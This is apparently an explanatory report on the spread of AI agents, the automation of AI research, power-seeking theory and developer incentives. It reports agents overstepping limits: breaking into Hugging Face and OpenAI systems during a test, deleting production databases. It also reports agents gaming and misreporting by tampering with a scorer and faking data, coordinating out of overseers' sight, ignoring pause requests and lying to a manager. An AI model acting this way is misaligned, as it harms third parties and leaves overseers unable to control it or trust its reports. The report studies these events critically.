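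*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, collects statements from 2025 in which companies spoke openly about their move to agents. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January that the first AI agents might join the workforce that year. Microsoft devoted its developer conference to the "age of AI agents", and Google announced agents that could learn a task from one demonstration. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that agents make business sense because users want them and investors are excited about them. The announcements are good evidence of what companies intended to build, and perhaps of what they thought investors wanted to hear, but weaker evidence of what customers do with the products.

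### Who uses agents

According to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025), Anthropic classified 57 percent of Claude use in early 2025 as collaboration and 43 percent as automation, in which the model performs the task directly.

The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people about their organisations in May and June 2026. It defined agents as systems that act in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow by themselves. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40 percent of respondents from organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion said theirs was scaling agents, meaning that it had gone beyond experiments and pilots. That share was up from 27 percent a year earlier, while the share at smaller organisations stayed at 22 percent.

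Chatbots are still more common than agents. Forty-seven percent of respondents said their organisations were scaling chatbots across the enterprise, compared with about 20 percent for agents. No more than about 12 percent were scaling agents in any one business function. A bank that uses agents only to handle IT requests counts toward the 40 percent, so that figure measures how many large firms have made a serious start, not how much of their work agents do.

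Respondents reported less change in earnings than in adoption. Only 37 percent attributed any of their organisation's earnings before interest and tax to AI, about the same as in 2025, although 80 percent said AI had made them personally more productive. About 20 percent said operating costs had limited their use of AI. But 32 percent said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build the same thing with coding agents. This is stronger evidence of demand than self-reported productivity because it reflects a purchasing decision.

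An AI company's total revenue is a poor measure of demand for agents, because a single subscription can pay for both chat and agentic work. A customer's spending on a particular agent is a clearer measure. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines the records of a mid-sized software company whose monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. The number of code changes each developer proposed rose only about 1.7-fold over the same months, so the cost per proposed change rose from about $1.60 to about $19. The company set no limit on usage, so its engineers had little reason to economise, but it evidently thought the agents were worth about twenty times what it had first paid per developer.

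### What counts as an agent

The number of products called agents is a less reliable measure. The first AI Agent Index, a public database, covered 67 systems in February 2025, according to the Center for AI Policy's *New Analysis of AI Agents Highlights a Serious Lack of Safety Oversight* (2025). The later 2025 edition covers only 30 because it includes only prominent systems, and it reports that releases accelerated sharply in 2024 and 2025.

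The index also rates autonomy on a scale up to level 5, with higher levels for less human involvement. Chat agents are at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at 4 or 5. Enterprise agents are at level 1 or 2 during design and at levels 3 to 5 once deployed. The word "agent" therefore covers both products that wait for a person at every turn and products that run with almost no human involvement.

*Agents Without Agency* (Timaite and Castelle, 2025) gives a reason to distrust the label "agent". It argues that agency emerges from social interactions and is not a property found inside a single system. Companies may still have an incentive to convince the public that their models are agents, because blame for a failure can then fall on an opaque network instead of the company that built it. The word may also help attract customers and investors. If sellers apply it to ordinary chatbots, surveys that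 ask about agents will overstate adoption.

Timaite and Castelle identify a motive for companies to exaggerate, but not how much they do so. McKinsey's definition should limit exaggeration in its survey if respondents read it and apply it strictly. Even McKinsey's Michael Chui, discussing the 2025 survey in IT Brief Australia, contrasted the "hype cycle" with actual use of agents, which he called "not yet widespread". Records of what programmers produced depend much less on what people call the software.

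### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of the company that He and colleagues studied set several hundred engineers the goal of using AI to double their productivity within twelve months. The measure was merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program, which a colleague normally reads before anyone merges it into the main version.

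The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. To find out how much of this increase came from AI, He and colleagues studied the records of 802 developers. They compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46 times what it would otherwise have been. The gain was about 12 percent when a developer first adopted AI and grew with months of use.

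The size of the gain is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two alternative methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, estimate average gains of about 14 and 18 percent, neither statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a benefit that grows with practice. Adoption raised output by 44 percent in repositories (where a project's code is stored) created since 2022, but by only 12 percent in older ones, where the increase could have been due to chance. Because this company was enthusiastic about AI and paid for unlimited use, He and colleagues consider their results an upper bound for the industry.

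Human review then became the bottleneck, as Gwern's argument predicts. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. AI-written pull requests took about 20 percent longer to merge after a person first looked at them than others of similar size by the same author in the same month.

The company dealt with this mostly by having software review code. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

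People reviewed more pull requests in total, even though they reviewed a smaller share of them. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. On these figures, the number that people reviewed rose from 89 to about 211, and the number they commented on rose from 39 to about 65. The number that no human reviewed grew far faster, from 11 to about 99.

This didn't cause an obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature. The company behaved like the shop that drops review when it expects the savings to exceed the losses. However, He and colleagues' measures don't capture outages, security flaws or code that will be hard to maintain, and some of these may take years to become expensive.

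Human review of code has declined less at other organisations. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. By the end of the period, about 17 percent of pull requests showed traces of AI use. People reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests without such traces throughout the period, roughly the same share as before agents arrived. The share was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI. This gap disappears after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few very prolific users account for it.

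*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that in open-source software, 79 percent of merged pull requests made by people working with AI received no outside review or comment. But many open-source projects have only one or two active members, so some of this code would have gone unreviewed anyway.

### From code to finished software

More code is useful only if it becomes software that people want. Demirer and colleagues tested whether it does, using records from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, so that few people in the comparison group would already be using the tool.

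Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code. They made 2.8 times as many commits, which are saved sets of changes, and 2.5 times as many pull requests. But they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and produced 1.3 times as many releases, the packaged versions that users install.

Demirer and colleagues explain this by the human work that remains at each stage. In their model, the output of one stage, *X*, combines with human effort at the next, *H*. A simplified version that gives the two equal weight is

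$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where *Y* is the output of the next stage. The exponent −3 corresponds to their estimate that the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other, is 0.25. Suppose *X* and *H* both start at 1. If AI doubles *X* and people work as before, *Y* rises by 21 percent. If AI multiplies *X* by ten, *Y* rises by 26 percent, and even an unlimited supply of code would add almost nothing more. As with Amdahl's law, the remaining human work sets the limit. Output can rise further only if people do more or software takes over some of their part.

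The model fits the fall from 2.5 times as many pull requests to 1.3 times as many releases. It explains the largest drop, from 17.3 times as many lines of code to 2.8 times as many commits, less convincingly, because that drop happens before a colleague reviews anything. AI tools may use more lines to do the same job.

Users have seen little benefit so far. Demirer and colleagues also examined the Apple and Google app stores, the Chrome Web Store and the software site SourceForge. The number of new apps generally rose after mid-2025, although it changed little on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase on any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. Demirer and colleagues could not measure software that companies build for themselves. Some of the extra output may be software of this kind, since many of McKinsey's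 respondents had built something instead of buying it.

The three generations also allow a rough comparison between tools and agents. Autocomplete alone increased commits by about 40 percent. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the total increase to 140 percent, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180 percent. The first kind of agent multiplied commits by about 1.7, and the second by a further 1.2 or so. Most of the measured gain therefore came from products that work alongside a programmer, but autonomous agents are the newest, and companies have had less time to reorganise around them.

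### AI's share of AI research

AI companies have an especially strong reason to automate their own research, since better AI can speed up further research. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), this system could set its own research questions. OpenAI intends to keep it under human supervision, but it would still do more of the goal-setting than a typical business leaves to its software.

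By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. Before June, total agent time had been less than total human time. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, consumed more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the ratio measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. One person can run several agents at once, and the time an agent spends on a hopeless approach counts the same as productive time. OpenAI also reports that more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still chose the research priorities and judged the results.

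Anthropic describes its progress on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL3, AI performs large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at the level of collaboration or above, and none was at AL5.

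Both companies measured their own progress from internal records, and OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary. Other evidence is easier to check but less relevant to original research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and reached the top of the scale fifteen months later. But in this test somebody else has already chosen the question, designed the study and collected the data.

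Anthropic also has the bottleneck that He and colleagues describe. Claude writes about 80 percent of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and human code review has become the constraint. Anthropic relies heavily on software to monitor its agents. Mint reports that in August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before it happens, and another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 cases a week reach a person.

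METR, the outside non-profit that measures time horizons, studied the pace of research at Anthropic from August to October 2026, with access to unpublished results and interviews with staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI, but was very unsure of this number too.

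Staff told METR that AI mostly assisted researchers and that fully autonomous contributions were not the main source of progress. In informal polls, employees had estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence, partly because a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do. The difference between a 12-fold and a twofold speedup resembles the difference Demirer and colleagues found between writing code and releasing software.

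METR's report is hard to verify because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted this criticism in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the removed details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

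### How the prediction has held up

Gwern and Ngo correctly predicted that developers would build agents. The leading companies deliberately train and sell agents, use them heavily in their own research, and want them to take on more of it. Large firms are adopting them too, most clearly for programming. The company that He and colleagues studied also reduced human review when it slowed work down, as predicted, although its reviewers were still working hard.

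The evidence does not yet support the stronger claim that customers will abandon tools because agents deliver much better results. Chatbots remain more widespread than agents, most firms report no effect on earnings, and the extra code has produced only a modest increase in finished software. Some of the gains may be delayed while firms reorganise their work, as happened with earlier computers.

None of these figures measures whether agents have acquired goals of their own. The records mostly show people assigning tasks and agents completing them, often with help. A coding agent that finishes a pull request and stops fits Drexler's account of bounded services quite well. An automated researcher that chose its own questions would fit it much less well, and OpenAI doesn't expect to have one until 2028.

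## What follows for safety if agency is built in?

When a chatbot gives bad advice, a person has to act on it before it does any damage. An agent's mistakes take effect immediately, and the agent may take many more steps before anyone checks its work. The Straits Times' *AI pioneer calls for digital trails and clearer accountability for AI agents* (2026) gives two examples. In 2026 a coding agent from Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude, deleted the software firm PocketOS's whole production database and its back-ups. In 2025 an agent from Replit wiped a company's database despite an instruction to freeze all changes, then generated fake data that covered up errors.

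Neither agent needed a goal of its own to do this. Narrower permissions and back-ups out of the agent's reach would limit such accidents, as they do with careless employees. An agent with a reason to get around precautions is a greater worry.

### Instrumental convergence

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain instrumental goals would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in many situations. *AGI safety from first principles* lists self-preservation, gaining resources, developing technology and self-improvement as examples. A machine will get further with more computers and without anyone switching it off, whether its goal is to cure malaria or compute digits of pi.

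Ngo argues that this becomes dangerous only if the agent's final goals are large enough in scale to benefit from such steps, and the agent pursues the steps even when they lead to extreme outcomes. An agent whose only goal is to settle today's refund requests would gain little from a second data centre. Someone who wants to end malaria has an enormous goal and could use more money, but most such people would not rob a bank, because they also follow rules about how to act. Ngo thinks it isn't yet clear that AGIs will meet both conditions.

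### What the theorem about power proves

Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the thesis a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They measure the power of a position by how well an ideal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\!\left[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\right]$$

Here *s* is the position, *R* is a reward function drawn at random, and *V*\* is the most reward an agent could collect starting from *s*. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values later rewards, and the fraction in front rescales the total to an average per step.

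Suppose every final outcome gets a random reward between 0 and 1. A position that leads to only one outcome has a power of 1/2, the average reward. If the agent can choose between two outcomes, the position has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random rewards. With nine outcomes, the power rises to 9/10.

The agent now chooses between shutting down, which leads to one outcome, and staying on, which leaves nine others open. Each of the ten is equally likely to be the best, so staying on is the right choice for 90 percent of reward functions. Turner and colleagues proved general results of this kind for environments with a finite number of states and suitable symmetries. They swapped rewards between outcomes and showed that, for most arrangements of the same rewards, the best outcome is among those available through the choice that keeps more options open.

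The theorem concerns ideal agents with goals drawn from a symmetrical range. Developers don't draw goals at random. Few reward functions in that range favour shutting down on request, but a company may train for one of them. Training also produces systems that fall short of the ideal, perhaps in ways that make them less inclined to keep their options open.

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues that even if we assume a superintelligent agent has random goals, decision theory gives at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe. He distinguishes the claim that power would be useful for most goals from the claim that such an agent would pursue it. He finds that random goals do favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's present desires or allow more choices later, but he finds no similar bias toward the other items on Bostrom's list,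 such as gaining resources.

A bias can also be real but small. If an agent has 1,000 possible courses of action and is twice as likely to choose a grab for power as any other single one, it will still grab for power only about 0.2 percent of the time. Counting possible goals therefore cannot establish how a trained agent will behave, because that depends on which goals training produces.

### Carlsmith's chain of premises

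Carlsmith's 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, breaks the case for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. It concerns systems that have advanced capabilities, make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
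| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
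| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

If the incentives were half as likely to be strong, the second figure would be 40 percent and the final one about 2.6 percent. Halving the probability of any other premise would lower the final figure just as much. But weaker incentives would probably also lower the probability of the fourth premise, because fewer systems would be deployed and there would be fewer chances for one to go wrong.

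On the other hand, certainty about the incentives would raise the estimate only to 6.4 percent, while certainty about the third premise, that safe agents are difficult to build, would raise it to almost 13 percent. Someone who thinks events since 2021 have confirmed the first two premises would get 9.9 percent from Carlsmith's remaining numbers. Carlsmith later raised his own estimate to more than 10 percent.

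The product of six probabilities is very sensitive to modest changes in them. Six premises at 90 percent each give 53 percent, while six at 70 percent give 12 percent. The chain is more useful for locating disagreements than for its final figure. Experiments on trained models can help most with the third premise.

### Does training models to act make them less safe?

Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, trained models on records of agents completing harmless tasks, then tested whether this made them more likely to carry out harmful ones. They used three open models for web browsing, and the same three plus GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash for coding.

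Every model completed more of the harmful tasks afterwards. On the web tasks, Llama 3.1 8B's completion rate rose from 24 to 62 percent, and its refusal rate fell from 32 to 8 percent. On the harmful coding tasks, Gemini's completion rate rose from 50 to 78 percent, and its refusal rate fell from 20 to 3 percent.

Part of this increase comes from greater competence. Before training, Llama succeeded at only 2 percent of a set of ordinary web tasks, so it would also have failed at many harmful ones it was willing to try. If training had changed only how often Llama refused, and not its success rate on the tasks it attempted, it would have completed about 32 percent of the harmful tasks instead of 62. Two of the three models refused more harmful web tasks after training, yet completed at least twice as many as before. Whether an agent has become more willing or more able matters for the question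 of goals, though not to a potential victim.

The lost caution was also easy to restore. Forcing Llama's replies to begin with "I can't" made it refuse every harmful web task, but more than halved its success on harmless ones. Hahm and colleagues then used a program to search for better opening phrases, which restored many refusals with little loss of performance. The loss of caution therefore looks more like a weakened habit of refusing than a new desire to do harm. The experiment tested whether the models would carry out harmful requests, so it could not detect goals that nobody had given them.

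Later work separates the effect of learning to act from the effect of the particular examples. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) compared several models trained on records of tool use. Their scores fell by similar amounts on general tests of safety and truthfulness, but differed clearly on tests of harmful behaviour by agents. Some of the records came from a model told to act badly, and deleting the bad actions did not remove the effect on models trained on those records. When the source model had no such instruction, the result depended on which model had written the records. Something in the remaining text apparently passed on the tendency, but the paper does not identify it.

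The models showed this harm to different degrees, which suggests that learning to act does not always cause it. The differences also suggest that developers can influence how an agent turns out, but that they may not spot the relevant feature of the data by reading it.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found something similar for narrow training that does not involve acting. Models trained to write insecure code can start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. This began after the models had learned the coding task, so stopping training early could avoid the problem. With GPT-4o, training in much smaller steps removed 76.5 percent of the bad behaviour and kept 97.7 percent of the task performance.

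None of these experiments used the long reinforcement learning that produces the strongest agents. The main concern with that training is reward hacking, earning the reward in a way the developers didn't intend. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites recent evidence that reward hacking generalises widely, so a model that learns to cheat on one kind of task may also cheat on others. In July 2026 this happened on a much larger scale than in any laboratory study.

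### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of cyber-security tasks. Each agent had to use one specified software flaw to obtain a hidden piece of data, called a flag. The instructions ruled out any other method. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sealed-off environment without internet access.

Many of the ExploitGym tasks were impossible. Its creators estimate that, contrary to their intention, the specified flaw cannot produce the flag in 30 to 40 percent of cases. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

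METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents' work. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found it could leave messages for other agents through a shared internal service. It asked for help, and within hours more than 50 agents were using the service as a message board. About 1,200 eventually joined. Roughly 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and most of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

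The agents soon found a shortcut to the right flags and could have passed by submitting them. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and wrongly believed that OpenAI was running an automatic scorer that would check the record of their work and disqualify any agent that had cheated. Hundreds of them therefore spent days looking for ways to deceive or tamper with the scorer.

The agents targeted Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because they hoped to find information about the scorer there. One agent found exposed login details on 10 July. The next day, agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, and about 700 took part in the attack. They copied some private data and obtained credentials for other systems. Agents also broke into part of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI's security team connected the two intrusions on 20 July.

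METR found that agents often wrote in their private reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. This contradicts Fortune (2026), which suggested at the end of July, a month before these reports, that the models may not have regarded their work as cheating. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope, then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Between three and six agents in the whole set considered alerting a human, and none did.

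A few agents refused to take part. Others took part but ruled out some methods. For example, when one agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another vetoed this as manipulation. Most of the deception targeted the automatic scorer, and METR found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from people. About 7 percent of the records contained small falsifications by agents that were testing ways to fool the scorer. METR had to rely on AI systems to analyse most of the material and warns that these systems made mistakes, so the more detailed counts are approximate.

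### How well the incident fits the theory

The agents pursued instrumental goals that nobody had assigned. They sought internet access, credentials and shared tools that might be useful later, often without a clear idea of how. Some stopped working on their own tasks altogether.

The final goal, passing a test, was small. Ngo's condition about scale needs careful reading because a small goal limits an agent only if the agent can achieve it by modest means. Suppose passing is worth 1, and the agent estimates its chance of passing as zero by permitted methods and 2 percent if it breaks into another company. If it gives no weight to the harm of the break-in, even a 2 percent chance is worth taking, and so is any similar chance after it. An agent stays within bounds if it weighs the harm against the gain, treats its permissions as fixed, or will report that the task is impossible.

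The agents' attitude to their own survival fits the theory less well. Many took risks that could end their runs in order to gather information for others, and one accepted what another agent called "permadeath". Some believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they had little to lose. But METR also noticed no free-riding, which would be an obvious strategy for agents that cared only about their own scores.

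OpenAI believes the cooperation grew out of training in which models are allowed to work together on a shared task. Rare cases of unauthorised contact had appeared in training before the incident and became more common during one training run. Ngo had pointed out that if a group's members learn mainly to cooperate, the group may act as a goal-directed agent even if none of its members is highly agentic. The agents on the message board resembled such a group, though they sometimes blocked each other's work and ignored requests to pause.

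### Bengio's explanation and its rivals

In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, a September 2026 post, Bengio traces incidents like this one to imitation and reward, the two sources of implicit agency that he designed Scientist AI to avoid. He argues that after reinforcement learning, a system behaves as if rewards were still coming. He stresses that "seek" and "try" are shorthand for this behaviour and imply nothing about consciousness.

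On this view, training larger models for longer makes the problem worse unless the principles of training change, because such models are also better at finding unintended ways to succeed. According to TuttoTech's *Yoshua Bengio mette in guardia dagli agenti IA* (2026), Bengio connects this with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. For example, a test score is no longer a reasonable guide to an agent's skill once the agent learns to alter the program that calculates it.

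There is fairly good evidence that reward plays a role. OpenAI found that attempts to probe hidden files, evaluation code and system settings increased during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training went on to reinforce them. An older experiment suggests that imitation may play a role too. Digi24's *Cât de periculoasă poate fi IA când învață să înșele* describes a demonstration that the safety company Apollo Research showed at an international summit in November 2023. GPT-4, playing a trader at a struggling firm, traded on an inside tip despite a warning, then denied to its manager that it had known. Developers had not yet begun training models heavily on long tasks, so that kind of training cannot be the only source of such behaviour. The scenario's pressure and what GPT-4 had learned from human text may have been enough.

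Bengio also argues that it is rational for reward-seeking agents to collaborate when their goals overlap. That explains why agents with identical tasks share answers, but not why agents give up their own chances of success to help unrelated agents. OpenAI's explanation, that agents carry over a habit from settings where teamwork was permitted, fits the second behaviour better.

Others hold the company responsible. The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’* quotes Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, who says blaming the agent is a category error. She argues that software has no purposes beyond what its developers' specifications, incentives and tests produce, so the behaviour is evidence about the developer's precautions and not about an emerging will.

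A lot of evidence supports this too. OpenAI ran the tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have. It later found that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's scaffold and instructions. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some signs that its models were escaping their test environments and failed to act on others. In late May, one internal team had seen an agent using a message board.

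The two kinds of explanation are compatible. A flawed sandbox does no harm if the program inside never looks for a way out, and a persistent agent does much less harm in a secure sandbox. But the explanations imply different repairs. Changing the test environment prevents a repeat of this incident, but if Bengio is right, more capable agents will find other gaps.

Nobody outside OpenAI has established how training produced the behaviour, and METR's investigation did not cover this question. According to The Decoder, METR thinks that to find out, researchers would need to run the models themselves, search the training data for similar behaviour, and ideally retrain models with parts of that data removed. If models trained without the teamwork tasks stopped contacting each other, that would strongly support OpenAI's explanation.

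It is also unclear how common such behaviour is outside tests. According to Digi24, a study funded by the UK's AI Security Institute found that user reports of deception by AI rose fivefold between October 2025 and March 2026. Reports could have risen that much because more people were using agents or had learned to look out for deception.

### Could developers build agents that stay under control?

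LeCun accepts that useful machines will have objectives and thinks their builders can design safe ones. His 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposes a machine that predicts the results of possible actions and chooses those with the lowest total penalty. Builders would fix some of the penalties permanently, so learning could not alter them. A kitchen robot might save five seconds by carrying a knife past a child, but a large built-in penalty for moving a blade near a person would make it take the longer route.

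Such a guardrail operates while the machine is choosing an action, whereas a language model's training only makes good behaviour more likely. But it works only if the machine recognises the child and predicts the danger correctly. A planner that searches many actions may also find a harmful one that its cost function rates as harmless, and Bengio's proposed guardrail faces the same difficulty. "Don't move a knife near people" is also much easier to specify than "don't gain more influence than the task requires". The agents in the July incident had no such component that their builders could have fixed in place.

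In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that controlling an agent depends on getting its values exactly right. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, with people still in charge. An agent would have to prove itself in less important jobs before anyone gave it more responsibility, so one that took instructions too literally or ignored obvious limits would fail early. Ordinary methods such as restricted access, monitoring and audits could then contain most accidents.

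The incident partly supports both sides of this argument. Better monitoring, an ordinary measure, would probably have stopped it. But the model was still in testing, and had not yet been given a responsible job, when it reached another company's servers. Gradual trust protects customers only if agents cannot do serious harm before anyone decides to trust them. The case for gradual trust is stronger for hospitals and banks, which can take years to adopt agents, than for AI companies' own research.

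An agent could also have the goal of staying under human direction. Ngo notes that even a highly agentic AI with this goal might never try to gain influence. The instrumental argument would then imply that the agent has a reason to preserve human control, since losing that control would be an obstacle to its goal.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) how uncertainty could create such deference. Let *u* be the value to a person of something a robot might do. If the robot lets the person decide, and the person allows the action only when *u* is positive, the result is at least as good on average as acting without asking or doing nothing:

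$$\mathbb{E}[\max(u, 0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[u],\, 0)$$

Suppose the action has a 70 percent chance of being worth 10 and a 30 percent chance of being worth −20. Acting without asking gives an average of 7 − 6 = 1. Letting the person decide gives an average of 7, because the person blocks the harmful cases. A robot built to pursue the person's goals therefore has a reason to leave its off-switch alone.

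That reason weakens as the robot becomes more confident or the person less reliable. If the robot is 99 percent sure that the action is good and the person makes the wrong decision 5 percent of the time, acting gives 9.7 and asking gives only about 9.4. The reason also depends on the robot aiming for what the person wants, which training may not achieve.

A deferential agent also has to know whom to obey. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions did not cover them. When another agent posted "GO" on the message board, the first agent took this as authorisation and went ahead. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, and to stop or ask when a task seems broken. The great majority of agents joined the attack, but some walked away, which shows that some restraint can survive group pressure.

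### Dangers that remain without agency

An AI without goals can still help people who have harmful ones. A predictor that answers any question about chemistry would be as useful for making poisons as for making medicines. Guardrails such as Scientist AI's withhold dangerous answers, but they work only if whoever runs the system keeps them on.

A system can also mislead people without planning beyond its current reply. Bengio gives the example of flattery, which training on human approval encourages. The consequences are sometimes tragic when a model confirms a troubled person's false beliefs. If a political campaign selected a simple chatbot's replies for changing votes, the chatbot could become persuasive in a way that served the campaign's aims.

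Over-reliance on AI is a less obvious problem. If 1,000 doctors each misjudge a different 1 percent of cases, colleagues will catch some of the errors, but if all 1,000 follow the same model, they may all make the same error, and no doctor's judgment will stand out as wrong. Ngo distinguishes AIs that seek power from AIs that gain it without aiming to, for example because humans hand it over. A government that always followed a tool's recommendations would give it great influence, even if the tool had no preference about the result.

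Finally, a small group with exclusive access to a very capable tool could gain an advantage over everyone else in science, finance or war. Agency could make this worse, because a ruler who gets plans from a tool still needs officials and soldiers to carry them out, and they can refuse. With reliable agents, the ruler would need far fewer people. Perfect obedience would solve the problem of agents with their own goals, but it would also remove this long-standing check on people who abuse power.

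## Could rules or agreements keep AI less agentic?

A developer that takes these dangers seriously may still build agents, because it could lose customers to a rival if it held back alone. Rules and agreements can help only if they change what each developer expects to gain or lose.

### A game between two developers

Suppose two equally capable companies, A and B, each choose between building only tools and building agents. The payoffs below are invented, and the first number in each cell is A's.

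| | B builds tools | B builds agents |
|---|---|---|
| A builds tools | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A builds agents | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If company B builds tools, company A gets 4 from building agents and 3 from building tools. If B builds agents, A gets 2 from agents and 1 from tools. A therefore does better with agents whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both build agents and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had built tools. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to build only tools doesn't solve it, because each company gains by breaking the promise whether or not the other keeps it.

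Now suppose that accidents or legal claims cost a lone agent-builder 2, so that its payoff falls from 4 to 2. If B builds tools, A now gets 3 from tools and only 2 from agents, so neither company has a reason to abandon an agreement to build tools. But if B builds agents, A still does better to build them too. If A thinks there is a probability *p* that B will build tools, A should hold back when

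$$3p + 1(1-p) > 2, \quad \text{that is, when } p > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Mutual restraint is stable if the companies trust each other enough, but so is a race.

The more companies there are, the harder it is to trust that all of them will hold back from building agents. Suppose a developer has nine rivals and thinks each has an independent 90 percent chance of holding back. The chance that all nine do so is 0.9<sup>9</sup>, or about 39 percent. If a single company building agents is enough to take everyone else's customers, the developer should build agents too.

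Liability would work better if it also applied when both companies built agents. Each company's payoff in that case would fall from 2 to 0, while a company that built tools when its rival built agents would still get 1. Building tools would then be the better choice whatever the rival did, so neither company would have to trust the other.

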